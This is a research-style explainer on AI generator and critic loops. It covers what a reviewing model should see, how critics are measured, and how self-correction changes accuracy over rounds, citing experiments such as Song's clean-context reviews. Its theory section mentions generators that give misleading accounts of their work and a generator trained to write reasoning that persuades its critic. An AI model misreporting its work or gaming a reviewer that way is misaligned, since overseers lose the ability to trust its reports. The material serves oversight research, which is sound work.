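# Generator and critic loops: what the critic should see, and whether repeated critique improves the work

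## What a generator and critic loop is

In a generator and critic loop, an AI model called the generator produces a piece of work, a second model called the critic looks for faults in it and reports or scores them, and the generator revises the work. Both are usually large language models, which read text and continue it. The work may be a computer program, a mathematical proof, an essay or the answer to a question, and the finished piece under review is called the artifact. Researchers also call the critic a reviewer, evaluator, verifier or judge.

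Designers of a generator and critic loop have to decide how much the critic should know about how the generator worked. Many hide that history so that the critic judges only the result. Designers also have to decide how many times to repeat the cycle, since each repetition takes time and money and may make good work worse.

### The loop, step by step

1. Produce: the generator reads the task and writes a first version.
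2. Critique: the critic reads that version and reports any faults.
3. Stop or continue: the loop ends if the critic reports nothing that matters, or if it has reached a set limit.
4. Revise: the generator reads the critique, writes a new version, and the loop goes back to step 2.

One pass of critique followed by revision is a round. Suppose the task is to write a function, in the programming language Python, that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n, including n. The generator writes:

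```python
def total(n):
    result = 0
    for i in range(1, n):
        result += i
    return result
```

For example, a generator writes a Python function, `total(n)`, to add the integers from 1 to n. It loops over `range(1, n)`, which stops at n − 1, so `total(5)` returns 10 instead of 15. In round one the critic reports that the sum leaves out n, and the generator changes the range to `range(1, n + 1)`. In round two the critic finds the answers correct but the method slow, and suggests the formula n(n + 1)/2. The generator replaces the Python loop with `return n * (n + 1) // 2`. The critic finds no problems in the next round, so the generator and critic loop stops.

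The first revision was a repair because it turned a wrong answer right. The second could have broken a working program, which is called damage. If the generator had mistakenly written n(n − 1)/2, `total(5)` would have returned 10 again. An external check, a signal that does not depend on any model's opinion, guards against this. Here, running `total(5)` and comparing the result with 15 would be enough.

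Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, wrote the loop out formally. In their notation M is the model, x the task, y_t the version after t rounds and fb_t the feedback on it. Each p is a set of instructions, and the double bar joins texts end to end:

```
y_0     = M(p_gen ‖ x)
fb_t    = M(p_fb ‖ x ‖ y_t)
y_(t+1) = M(p_refine ‖ x ‖ y_0 ‖ fb_0 ‖ ... ‖ y_t ‖ fb_t)
```

The same model writes the drafts, gives feedback and revises, with no extra training. The process stops after a fixed number of rounds (at most four in the experiments) or when the feedback contains a signal to stop. The model sees only the task and the current draft when it gives feedback, but when it revises it also sees every earlier draft and piece of feedback, which should help it avoid repeating a mistake.

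### What the critic may see

What a critic sees can determine whether it finds a fault. A critic that reads only the first version of `total` sees code that correctly adds the numbers from 1 to n − 1. It cannot know that n belongs in the sum unless it also has the task.

A model's context is all the text available to it when it answers. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the context holds every message, every file the model has read and the output of every command, according to the tool's documentation. A single debugging session can fill it with tens of thousands of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A session is one continuous conversation with one context, and a new session starts without the text of the old one. By the end of a long task, the generator's session contains the production history, which consists of the accumulated instructions, reasoning, drafts and tool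 results. A critic has a clean context if it works in a new session and sees the artifact without that history.

From least to most, a designer can show the critic:

1. The artifact alone. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, gave a new session nothing except the artifact and a standard prompt, which asked about factual accuracy, contradictions, fitness for the intended setting, possible misreadings and omissions.
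2. The task as well. Anthropic's documentation recommends a reviewer that sees the change to the code and the criteria for judging it, without the reasoning behind the change.
3. The trace, which is the log of an agent's plans, tool calls and tool results. (An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by running commands.) The critic in *Opera* (2026), a system for long programming tasks, reads the task and the run so far. It sees the 30 newest messages, with the long ones shortened, and the system drops older messages.
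4. The generator's reasoning, or its arguments for the result. In experiments by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the critic first takes a position on the bare answer. Only in a later exchange does it read the generator's case for that answer.
5. The whole conversation. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, added a request for criticism directly below the model's own answer, so that the critique came from the context that had produced the work.

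Song describes Self-Refine as a single-session method, but by its published equations the feedback step belongs at the second level of this list, because it takes no earlier drafts as input.

In practice, the difference between the extremes can be a single command. UT Austin's teaching slides *Sequential subagents* compare two requests. In one, the user asks the model to review the change it has just made. In the other, the user saves the change to a file and starts a new session with instructions to read that file and return only findings that someone can act on. According to the slides, the new context helps because it contains no earlier approval and no explanation for the model to defend, though it is "not automatically smarter".

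The designer of a loop decides separately what the critic may read and what it may do. The critic in *Opera* never runs a command or a test. OpenAI let its code reviewer read the whole repository and execute code. OpenAI reports that the reviewer then caught a larger share of the real faults, and that a larger share of its findings were real.

A same-model critic runs on the same model as the generator, even if it works in a new session with different context. *M-ArtAgent* (2026), a system that searches for influences between works of art, runs both roles on Claude Opus 4.5, but its critic has separate instructions and sees only the provisional verdict and the evidence for it. A cross-family critic runs on a model from a different developer or model family. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) adds a middle case, in which a model checks the work of a larger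 or smaller model from the same family. The paper also counts a base model as a separate family from its post-trained version, which has had further training to follow instructions or to reason. Some of its cross-family pairs are therefore more closely related than the name suggests.

### Three meanings of "adversarial"

Descriptions of these loops often use the word "adversarial", and it can refer to instructions, to training or to goals.

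In the weakest use, only a prompt telling the critic to find faults sets it against the generator. Anthropic's "adversarial review step" works this way, as does the critic in *M-ArtAgent*, which weighs three rival explanations of the evidence and lowers confidence in the verdict accordingly. Anthropic warns its users that a reviewer told to find gaps will usually report some, even in sound work. Programmers who act on every finding end up with needless layers of code and tests for cases that cannot happen.

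In a stronger use, the critic trains against the generator. *RLAC* (2025) describes a method in which the critic names one likely fault, such as a false statement in a biography or an input on which a program fails. An outside validator then checks the claim. If the fault is real, the critic scores 1 and the generator 0, and otherwise the scores are reversed. Training then adjusts both models. Because a single broken requirement is enough to fail a piece of work, a critic that reliably finds the weakest point makes it unnecessary to check the other requirements.

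The word can also describe agents with opposed goals who argue before a judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements to convince a human that they have given the most true and useful information. Only one can win. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on vacation. The first agent proposes Alaska and the second Bali. The first objects that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The human only has to settle this last point, not compare every destination in the world. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. Elasky and colleagues use a softer version,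 in which the critic may agree with the answer and both sides can win.

### The comparison with generative adversarial networks

The vocabulary of generators and adversaries recalls an older technique. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained two neural networks at once. A generator G turns random noise z into samples, such as images. A discriminator D looks at a sample x and returns one number, the probability that it came from real data and not from G. Training pushes D to raise the following quantity and G to lower it, where E stands for an average:

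```
E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]
```

"Generative Adversarial Nets" compares the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police, with each improving in response to the other. In theory, the contest ends when the fakes match the real data exactly. The discriminator then returns ½ for every sample because it can no longer tell real from fake.

Anthropic drew on this idea for one of its own loops, but the analogy is loose. Most agent loops don't change either model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Only the text in the two contexts changes, so the artifact may improve, but the next task starts with the same generator and critic. A discriminator also gives feedback as a single number, which is used to calculate how to adjust the generator's weights, whereas a critic writes comments for the generator to read. Finally, a discriminator tests resemblance,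 which isn't enough for a program, because it can look like a good engineer's work and still leave out the last number in a sum.

The analogy is most misleading about how the process should end. In theory, training has succeeded when the discriminator can only guess, but a critic that can only guess is useless. When such a critic reports no faults, the result looks the same as when a good critic has found nothing wrong. *RLAC* is closer to the original because both of its models learn, although an outside validator still decides whether a fault is real.

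### Origins, and why critics matter for oversight

The modern design grew out of scalable oversight, the AI safety problem of how people can give useful feedback on work they cannot easily evaluate. Much of language model training depends on human ratings. If the raters do not check carefully, a model can learn to produce answers that look good but contain systematic flaws.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained OpenAI models to write critiques of summaries. The critic received a question and an answer, and a further task asked for a new answer in light of the critique, which completes one round of the loop. People who had the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. This kind of help relies on the assumption that a critique is easier to check than the work itself, just as a bug is easier to confirm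 than to find. The measurements also suggested that even large models may have relevant knowledge about an answer that does not appear in their critiques.

Later that year, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used criticism to produce training data. A model answered a harmful request, then criticized and revised its answer several times, each time using a written principle drawn at random. The revised answers became training examples. In a second stage, a model compared pairs of answers using the same kind of principle, and its preferences supplied the reward for further training. People wrote the principles but did not label individual answers for harm. In 2023, Self-Refine used critique and revision to improve the current answer without any training, and the gains varied widely by task.

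Researchers are still testing the safety case for critics. Elasky and colleagues studied whether a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger model's answers to programming and logic problems. A judge with a critic did better than a judge that saw only the generator's defense of its answer in three of five model pairings, and no better in the other two. The critic helped where it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and where the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rebuttals added no measurable benefit. With only five pairings, this explanation of when critics help is more a hypothesis than a rule. Human judges may respond differently, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026).

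### Measuring a critic

A critic can miss a real fault or report one that does not exist, and a single score can hide which error it made. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) describes a test in which contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers. Critiques received separate ratings for whether they were comprehensive and whether they contained invented bugs or nitpicks.

The usual measures come from a table of counts. Suppose a critic reviews 100 answers, of which 40 are wrong:

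| | Critic rejects | Critic accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Correct answers | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 42 | 58 | 100 |

Recall is the share of wrong answers that the critic flags, here 30 of 40, or 75%. Precision is the share of its flags that are justified, here 30 of 42, or 71%. False acceptances are wrong answers that the critic accepts, here 10 of 40, or 25%. False rejections are correct answers that it rejects, here 12 of 60, or 20%. F1 combines precision and recall as twice their product divided by their sum, which here is 73%. It should be compared with a baseline, because a critic that rejected all 100 answers without reading them would still have an F1 of 57%, from a recall of 100% and a precision of 40%.

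Some researchers, including Lu and colleagues, instead call an answer "positive" when the critic accepts it, so their false positive is a false acceptance. Their precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, which is 48 of 58, or 83%, in the table. Lu and colleagues subtract the generator's accuracy, here 60%, from this precision and call the 23-point difference the verifier gain. It estimates how much accuracy would rise if the generator kept producing new answers until the critic accepted one.

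Counting is harder when one artifact contains several faults. Song planted five errors in each of 30 artifacts and matched the critic's findings to them by location and wording. Precision depends on the matching rule, and the critic's measured precision falls when it reports a real fault that nobody planted. There is also no natural way to count the places the critic rightly left alone, so a false rejection rate has no clear meaning.

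Which error is worse depends on how the verdicts are used. When they serve as rewards in training, Elasky and colleagues consider false acceptance worse, because it teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while false rejection only withholds a reward from good work. OpenAI made the opposite choice for the reviewer its engineers use every day, accepting slightly lower recall for higher precision because it reasoned that people bypass a noisy tool.

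## Theory: why the critic's context might matter, and how accuracy changes over rounds

An ideal judge would never do worse for having the production history. It could always set the history aside and reach the verdict it would have reached from the artifact alone, and it would use the extra text only where that improved the verdict. In symbols, let x be the artifact, h the history and V the expected quality of the best possible verdict:

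```
V(x, h) ≥ V(x)
```

The inequality holds because a critic that sees both x and h can still use any rule for judging x alone. By this argument, hiding the history may save reading time but cannot make the critic more accurate.

The argument assumes that the judge weighs each piece of the history correctly. Suppose 40% of a generator's programs are wrong, and the generator ends its log with "all edge cases handled" just as often for wrong programs as for right ones. The sentence carries no information, so an ideal judge still puts the chance of a fault at 40%. A critic that treats the sentence as four times as likely to accompany a right program lowers its estimate to 14%, and may accept the program without a closer look. The case for a clean context therefore depends on critics weighing information badly or generators giving misleading accounts. Training can make the second problem worse,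 because a generator rewarded for getting past a critic that reads its reasoning may learn to write reasoning that persuades the critic.

Real models can lose accuracy by reading more. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, gave two open-weight models the same 500 arithmetic problems. Alone, Llama 3.2 solved 83.8% of them and Mistral 34.6%. When Llama 3.2 also had Mistral's worked solutions to read, its accuracy fell to 67.4%. It corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but replaced 114 of its 419 right answers with wrong ones. An ideal reader would have ignored the bad solutions and lost nothing. Mistral's accuracy rose to 85.2% when it read Llama 3.2's solutions. Both models are fairly weak, and stronger ones may be better at discounting bad advice.

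### Four ways the history could mislead a critic

Designers who favor a clean context have several different flaws in mind, and each predicts something different.

| Proposed flaw | How it would work | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring on earlier decisions | The critic starts from choices already in the context and moves too little away from them | Changing the order of the text changes the verdict, and the critic tends to miss faults that follow from an early choice |
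| Leniency toward its own turns | The model treats what it wrote earlier in a conversation as a position to defend | The same artifact gets a harsher review when it arrives in a user's message |
| Weaker attention in long contexts | Important details get lost among instructions, files and command output | Irrelevant padding does as much harm as the real history, and a short history does little |
| Acceptance of stated intent | The critic checks the work against the generator's explanation of it | A wrong explanation hides a fault even in a new session, if it travels with the artifact |

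These flaws also need different remedies. Starting a new session removes the model's own turns, but the critic will still see any code comment that wrongly describes a function. Summarizing the history would make the context less crowded but might keep the anchor. If a model is lenient toward any text that resembles its own, only a different model will help. Moving the review from the old session to a new one changes several of these things at once, so if the result improves, we can't tell which flaw was responsible.

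Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, bases its case for reviewing in a new session mainly on context length. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, writes that a generator that has worked for hours has a context full of files, commands, abandoned approaches and corrected errors. As the context grows, the model makes worse decisions, an effect known as context rot. A reviewer in a new session starts with only the code change and looks up whatever else it needs. Yan is less worried about leniency, because two agents that run on the same model "don't have egos" and any bias they share comes from their training, which Yan assumes is of high quality. This argument depends heavily on that assumption, since a new session doesn't remove a bias that comes from training.

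Reitich's experiments also offer some evidence on anchoring. Llama 3.2 wrote four answers to each of 200 grade-school math problems, and Qwen 2.5 chose one. When the original answer came first, Qwen chose it 79% of the time. After Reitich shuffled the order, Qwen chose the original 28% of the time, close to the 25% expected from chance. It still chose whichever answer came first 67.5% of the time, so much of its apparent preference for the original was a preference for the first position.

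Removing that advantage by shuffling lowered the judge's overall accuracy slightly, from 79.5% to 77%, a difference of five problems. On the 28 problems where the original answer was wrong and a right alternative was available, shuffling raised accuracy from 46.4% to 64.3%. On the 81 where the answers differed but no alternative was better, it lowered accuracy from 71.6% to 59.3%. A critic anchored to the first version tends to keep it whether it is right or wrong, so a critic without that anchor should be most useful where the first version is often wrong.

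### Reasoning back from the artifact

Withholding the instructions from the critic may also help, because the critic must then work out from the code what the program does and whether that is sensible. Yan argues that such a critic can question things the generator took for granted, including mistakes in what the user asked for. Suppose a user asks for passwords to be stored as plain text so that support staff can read them out over the phone. A critic that has read the request may count the plain text as a requirement met, while one that sees only the code will probably report a security hole, which the user may want to know about.

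But the same ignorance hides other faults, such as the missing n in the earlier function `total`. *Seq@K* (2026) gives an idea of how much it helps a critic to know what counts as success. In one of its experiments, models repeatedly attempted 30 tasks, each graded on a list of criteria. With feedback from a critic that knew the criteria, Claude Opus 4.7 went on to satisfy 77.1% of those it had failed at first. With feedback from a critic that did not know them, it satisfied only 26%, less than the 37.2% it satisfied when it tried again without feedback. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash did benefit from the uninformed critic, but far less than from the informed one.

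The comparison probably overstates what an ordinary critic would gain from reading the task, because a grading list is closer to an answer key than to a user's request. Still, using a critic that knows too little can apparently be worse than using no critic.

### The case for sharing the history

In June 2025, ten months before recommending a clean context for review, Yan argued nearly the opposite. *Don’t Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025) advised developers to "share full agent traces, not just individual messages", and to rule out by default any design that did not. In its example, two agents misunderstand their parts of a project to clone the video game Flappy Bird. One builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., and the other builds a bird that moves nothing like the one in the game. A third agent then has to combine the two.

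Yan argues that giving every agent a copy of the original request does not solve this. In practice, the user and the agent have usually exchanged many messages, and the agent has looked things up before dividing the work. Any detail from those earlier steps may change what the request means. Yan's other principle is that actions carry implicit decisions. An agent that draws a background also chooses a visual style, whether or not it writes that choice down, and another agent that cannot see the choice will make a conflicting one.

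This is a serious objection when applied to critics. Suppose that, halfway through the conversation, the user of `total` explains that the figures for day n are incomplete and should be left out. The generator correctly writes `range(1, n)`. A critic that has only the original task reports the omission of n as an error, which is a reasonable conclusion from that task but wrong given the user's explanation. If the generator accepts the criticism, it breaks a correct program. If it refuses, a new critic with another clean context may raise the same objection in the next round, and the loop has no natural stopping point.

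Other findings will push the work out of scope. For example, the critic may suggest restructuring a module the user asked to leave alone, or adding checks the user has already declined. It will also miss any requirement the user added along the way.

The two articles conflict less than their titles suggest. The 2025 argument is mainly about agents that write different parts of the same product. Yan already approved then of how Claude Code used secondary agents, which answered questions but didn't write code, so that what they read stayed out of the main agent's context. A critic that only reports faults has a similar role. In 2026 Yan still wanted a single agent to do all the writing, but reported that review worked best when the generator and critic shared no context beforehand. The article gives no figures for that comparison.

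Cognition withholds context from only some second models. When a smaller model asks a larger one for advice in the middle of a task, Yan recommends passing on a copy of the full context, because the adviser may otherwise not be fully informed. An adviser needs to know what has happened in order to help decide what to do next, whereas a reviewer can find many faults by reading the finished work.

Yan answers the objection about deliberate choices by letting the generator use its knowledge of the conversation to filter the critic's findings. This is meant to prevent endless loops, disobedience to the user and work outside the task. But the generator then decides which criticisms of its own work to accept, and the conversation history may bias that decision.

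A generator can leave good criticism unused. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used 4,181 competition math problems to compare a pipeline of a planner, a solver and a reviewer with a discussion among three equal agents, who all had to approve an answer before submitting it. The pipeline's reviewer was more precise, with 86.1% of its warnings pointing to a real error, against 64.4% in the discussion. But after a useful critique, the pipeline changed its answer only 33.6% of the time, against 93.5% for the discussion, and it solved fewer problems, 85.2% against 89.2%.

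Requiring the solver to acknowledge each critique made the pipeline less accurate. Placing the reviewer's advice directly in the solver's working context closed part of the gap. The two designs differ in too many ways to attribute the whole difference to unused criticism. The discussion also used about 50% more tokens.

A compromise is to show the critic everything the user asked for, including later changes, but withhold the generator's reasoning. This mostly answers the objection about missing requirements, though the critic is then less likely to question the instructions. Someone also has to extract the user's decisions from a long conversation, and if the generator writes that summary, it may include its own account of the work.

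### When a round helps

Whatever the critic sees, a round can change accuracy in only two ways, by repairing wrong answers and by damaging right ones. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, defined a rate for each. The confidence level, CL, is the chance that a right answer stays right. The critique score, CS, is the chance that a wrong answer becomes right. If A is the accuracy before the round, then

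```
next accuracy = CL × A + CS × (1 − A)
```

For any single round this is plain bookkeeping. Subtracting A from both sides gives the change:

```
change = CS × (1 − A) − (1 − CL) × A
```

The first term is the share of all answers that the round repairs, and the second is the share that it damages. The round helps when repairs exceed damage, which is the same as

```
CS / (1 − CL) > A / (1 − A)
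```

The right-hand side rises steeply as the generator improves. Reitich notes that it is 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%. At 95% there are 19 right answers for every wrong one, so a round that makes more than about 5% of the right answers wrong will lower accuracy even if it corrects every wrong one. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) describes this as a base-rate effect that is especially relevant to reasoning models, which already answer most questions correctly.

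*MatSciBench* (2025), a test of materials science, shows this effect in practice. Five models reviewed their own answers and made 342 worse and 233 better. Accuracy fell by 2.6% on easy questions but by only 1.1% on hard ones, where fewer answers were right to begin with. In 69.6% of the cases where an answer got worse, the model had identified a nonexistent error in its original answer.

Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, independently derived the same threshold and tested it on seven models in 2026. Accuracy rose by 3.4 percentage points for o3-mini and 0.6 for Claude Opus 4.6, and stayed level for o4-mini. All three had damage rates below about 0.5%. The other models, including GPT-5, lost accuracy. Telling GPT-4o-mini to verify its answer before changing anything cut its damage rate from 2% to zero and turned a 6.2-point loss into a 0.2-point gain.

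Net accuracy can hide how many right answers a revision damages and how many wrong ones it repairs. Reitich re-examined a published result in which GPT-4 fell from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after reviewing its own work. The totals fit eight damaged answers and no repairs, but they fit 17 damaged answers and nine repairs just as well. Telling these cases apart requires a record of each answer before and after the revision.

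When a separate critic decides what the generator should revise, the repair rate and the damage rate are each the product of the probabilities of three successive steps. A wrong answer is repaired if the critic flags it, the generator acts on the criticism and the new version is right. A correct answer is damaged if the critic rejects it, the generator acts on the criticism and the revision makes the answer wrong.

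The critic in the earlier table had a recall of 75% and a false rejection rate of 20%, and 60 of the 100 answers were right. If the generator revises every rejected answer, fixing half of the wrong ones and breaking a quarter of the right ones, CS is 37.5%, the damage rate is 5%, and one round raises accuracy from 60% to 72%. If it revises only a third of the rejected answers, chosen at random, both rates fall by two thirds and accuracy rises only to 64%.

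### From one round to many

A theory of repeated rounds needs one more assumption. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, assume that CL and CS stay the same in every round. Accuracy then moves toward the point where repairs and damage balance, and setting the next accuracy equal to A gives that limit:

```
limit = CS / (1 − CL + CS)
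```

Subtracting the limit from both sides of the original formula shows how quickly accuracy gets there. Each round leaves a fraction CL − CS of the remaining distance, so after t rounds, starting from accuracy A_0,

```
A_t = limit − (CL − CS)^t × (limit − A_0)
```

The limit does not depend on the starting accuracy. Another round raises accuracy when it is below the limit and lowers it when it is above.

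One experiment with olympiad problems supplies convenient numbers. Of 100 answers, 52 were right at the start. A round of revision repaired 9 of the 48 wrong answers and damaged 3 of the 52 right ones. CS is therefore 9/48, or 0.1875, and CL is 49/52, or about 0.942. If those rates persist, the theory predicts:

| Rounds | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.70 |
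| 10 | 0.75 |
| Limit | 0.76 |

The first round adds 6 points, the second about 4.5 and the third about 3.4. A generator that started at 90% with the same two rates would drop to about 87% after one round and eventually to the same 76%.

That predicted limit is unreliable because it depends on a handful of answers. If the round had made one right answer wrong instead of three, the limit would be 0.91. If it had made five wrong, the limit would be 0.66. Accuracy after one round would differ much less, at 0.60 and 0.56.

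An external check is valuable because it can prevent damage. If a test can identify right answers and stop the loop from changing them, CL is 1 and the predicted limit is 100% for any repair rate above zero. In the olympiad example, the first two rounds would give accuracies of 0.61 and 0.68. Yang and colleagues conclude that their theory "almost announces the death of intrinsic self-correction", meaning revision without outside feedback.

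The rates the group measured in 2024 differ considerably between models. The table gives results for GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, after the researchers asked each model the same question a second time. The last column gives the limit, calculated by putting the measured rates into the formula.

| Model | Accuracy before | CL | CS | Accuracy after | Implied limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
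| Llama3-8B | 71.0% | 91.7% | 44.9% | 78.1% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 61.2% | 95.9% | 5.6% | 60.9% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95.7% | 99.9% | 7.5% | 95.9% | 99% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6% | 96.8% | 23.9% | 92.1% | 88% |

GPT-4 Turbo repaired a larger share of its wrong answers than Qwen2.5-72B did, but it still lost accuracy because it started above the limit that its accuracy approaches over repeated rounds. All of these models are now old, so their rates are weak evidence of how current models would behave.

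Instructions also change these rates. When Yang and colleagues told Llama3-8B to look for errors in its GSM8K answers, CS rose by 3 points and CL fell by 14. By the formula, that lowers the accuracy limit from 84% to 68%, below the model's starting accuracy. Telling the model to be confident had the opposite effect, so it corrected fewer wrong answers but also changed fewer correct answers to wrong ones. They found it hard to improve both rates at once by changing the prompt, but a form of extra training improved both.

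### What a clean context should do to the two rates

The model gives a way to measure how context affects the critic. Anchoring and leniency both make a critic keep existing answers, so they should raise CL and lower CS. If a clean context removes them, the critic should repair more wrong answers and damage more correct ones. Reitich's results with shuffled answers fit this pattern, with the estimated repair rate rising from 25.5% to 34.9% and the damage rate from 1.7% to 8.4%. Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often the generator was right to begin with.

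If a less crowded context helps a critic attend to the relevant details, the critic should instead find more real faults and invent fewer, so repairs should rise and damage should fall. A critic that lacks a requirement should lead to fewer repairs and more damage. Reporting repair and damage rates separately can therefore help distinguish the explanations, which a single accuracy figure cannot do.

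In another of Reitich's experiments, Llama 3.2 broke more working programs when it was given more context. It revised 357 programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 when it saw only the task and the program, and 100 when it also saw material written by Mistral. Because every program worked at the start, the experiment could not show whether that material would have helped repair broken ones. It also doesn't separate the effect of a longer context from the effect of added text that may have been misleading.

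### Whether the rates stay constant

The prediction for many rounds depends on CL and CS staying constant. Yang and colleagues tested it by estimating both rates from a single round and comparing the predicted curve with five actual rounds. The curves matched closely for the combinations they tried, which covered eight models and eight datasets but not every pairing. They also artificially set Llama3-8B's starting accuracy to values between 0% and 100%, and accuracy converged to the same final value each time. Their direct check that CL and CS hardly change from round to round covers only Llama3-8B.

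Their procedure favors the assumption because each round repeated the question and included only the model's latest answer, so the input had the same form in the fifth round as in the first. In many other loops, the input changes more between rounds. Self-Refine gives the reviser every earlier draft and critique, and a critic's new comments may differ from its old ones. *RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) kept earlier critiques and corrections in the context, and the results varied by model. The benefit of critique declined steadily over the rounds for Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral Large and the math version of Qwen2.5-72B. It remained stable for the general version of Qwen2.5-72B, and o1-mini kept a strong advantage throughout.

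Even without any memory, the rates can change between rounds because some wrong answers are harder to repair than others. In the olympiad example, suppose that 36 of the 48 wrong answers are beyond the model's ability and each of the other 12 has a three in four chance of repair. The first round still repairs 9 answers, on average, and damages 3. Most of the easy errors are then gone, so even if the newly damaged answers are as easy to repair as the original 12, the second round repairs only 4.5 on average and damages 3.3. Accuracy reaches 0.59, instead of the 0.63 expected with constant rates, and then stops improving. An external check that prevented all damage would raise the limit only to 0.64, because the model would still get the 36 hard problems wrong.

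Both versions of the example have the same accuracy after one round, so a designer who measures only that round and extrapolates could expect an accuracy of 0.76 and get 0.59.

Some evidence suggests that real loops run out of easy errors. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models make fewer but deeper mistakes, such as setting a problem up wrongly, which are harder to fix than arithmetic slips. Calculation mistakes made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of a stronger DeepSeek model's. The DeepSeek model's correction rate leveled off at 20% after the first round, while GPT-3.5's kept rising through the third, to 68%. If the DeepSeek model had kept fixing a fifth of its remaining errors each round, it would have fixed about 49% of them by the third round, ignoring any damage.

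Smaller gains in later rounds don't refute the theory, since constant rates also produce them. *KOR-Bench* (2024), a set of reasoning puzzles, found the largest improvements in the first two of up to five rounds, which either constant or changing rates could explain. A rising damage rate is stronger evidence against the theory. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) reports that early repairs to open-ended answers were followed by drift, with right answers changed to wrong ones at a growing rate. Multiple-choice answers were more stable, but the models seldom corrected a wrong one. Accuracy generally stopped improving after one or two rounds for both types of answer.

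Other loops perform better. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) found that repairs continued as the number of refinements grew, while damage stayed limited. Its method compares many parallel attempts and includes an explicit critique step, so it may avoid some of the drift that affects a single chain of revisions.

Reitich tested a related assumption, that a designer can predict the next step from whether the current answer is right or wrong, without knowing anything else about its past. Mistral answered a problem, answered it again after reading Llama 3.2's solution, and then Qwen 2.5 checked and corrected the result. Multiplying the rates for the two steps gave predictions within 2 to 6 percentage points of the measured outcome on average, but the largest gap in any group of problems was 13 points. Rates pooled over all difficulty levels predicted final accuracy to within 0.8 points on the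 original mix of problems, but were off by 7.1 points on average when all the problems came from a single level. Using separate rates for each level cut that error to 3.8 points. Repeated revision similarly changes the mix, because each round removes the errors that were easiest to repair.

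## Experiments comparing review in the same session with review in a new one

A simple way to test clean context is to have one model review an artifact twice, once in the session that produced it and once in a new session. Song did this in the Cross-Context Review experiments and at first reported a clear advantage for the new session, but most of it disappeared on re-analysis. Other researchers have made smaller changes, such as moving text from the model's side of a conversation to the user's, and some of these had large effects.

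### Song's four conditions

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten Python functions or classes, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean. Song then had the model plant five errors in each, 150 in total. Each artifact got one error of every kind that the standard review prompt asks about, including factual mistakes and omissions. For example, a function for counting business days skipped Sundays but not Saturdays, and a presentation script credited OpenAI with a protocol that Anthropic had created.

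The same model looked for the errors under four conditions:

1. Self-review, in the session that had produced the artifact.
2. A second self-review, in the same session after the first.
3. Subagent review, in a new session that contained the artifact and the user's original request.
4. Cross-Context Review, in a new session that contained only the artifact.

Each condition covered all 30 artifacts three times, for a total of 360 sessions across all conditions. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) later recalculated the averages from the session records, leaving out one run for reasons explained below.

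| Condition | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-Context Review | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Self-review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Subagent review | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Second self-review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

Cross-Context Review was significantly better than the second self-review (p = 0.004 after correction for multiple comparisons), meaning that two equally good methods would rarely differ this much by chance. It was not significantly better than subagent review (p = 0.057) or a single self-review (p = 0.26).

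Review in a new session caught slightly fewer of the planted errors than a single self-review, with recall about a point lower. Its F1 was slightly higher because its precision was higher, but precision is hard to interpret here because real faults that nobody planted count as false alarms. In every condition the critic missed more than 70% of the planted errors.

### What the second version of the paper withdrew

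The first version of Song's paper reported that Cross-Context Review beat all three alternatives, including a single self-review (28.6% against 24.6%, p = 0.008). But that p-value came from only the first of the three runs, which was unusually favorable to the new session. These are the F1 scores for each run:

| Condition | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-Context Review | 37.2% | 25.0% | 23.7% |
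| Self-review | 25.7% | 28.6% | 19.4% (excluded) |
| Subagent review | 23.8% | 20.8% | 26.9% |
| Second self-review | 18.7% | 22.5% | 23.9% |

In run 1, review in a new session scored more than 11 points higher than every other condition. It scored lower than self-review in run 2 and slightly lower than the second self-review in run 3, so even the one significant result depends heavily on run 1.

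In the third self-review run, 92% of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. Song could not confirm that they were unedited model output, and excluded the run. It was the weakest self-review run, so excluding it raised the self-review average by about 2.5 points and narrowed the gap.

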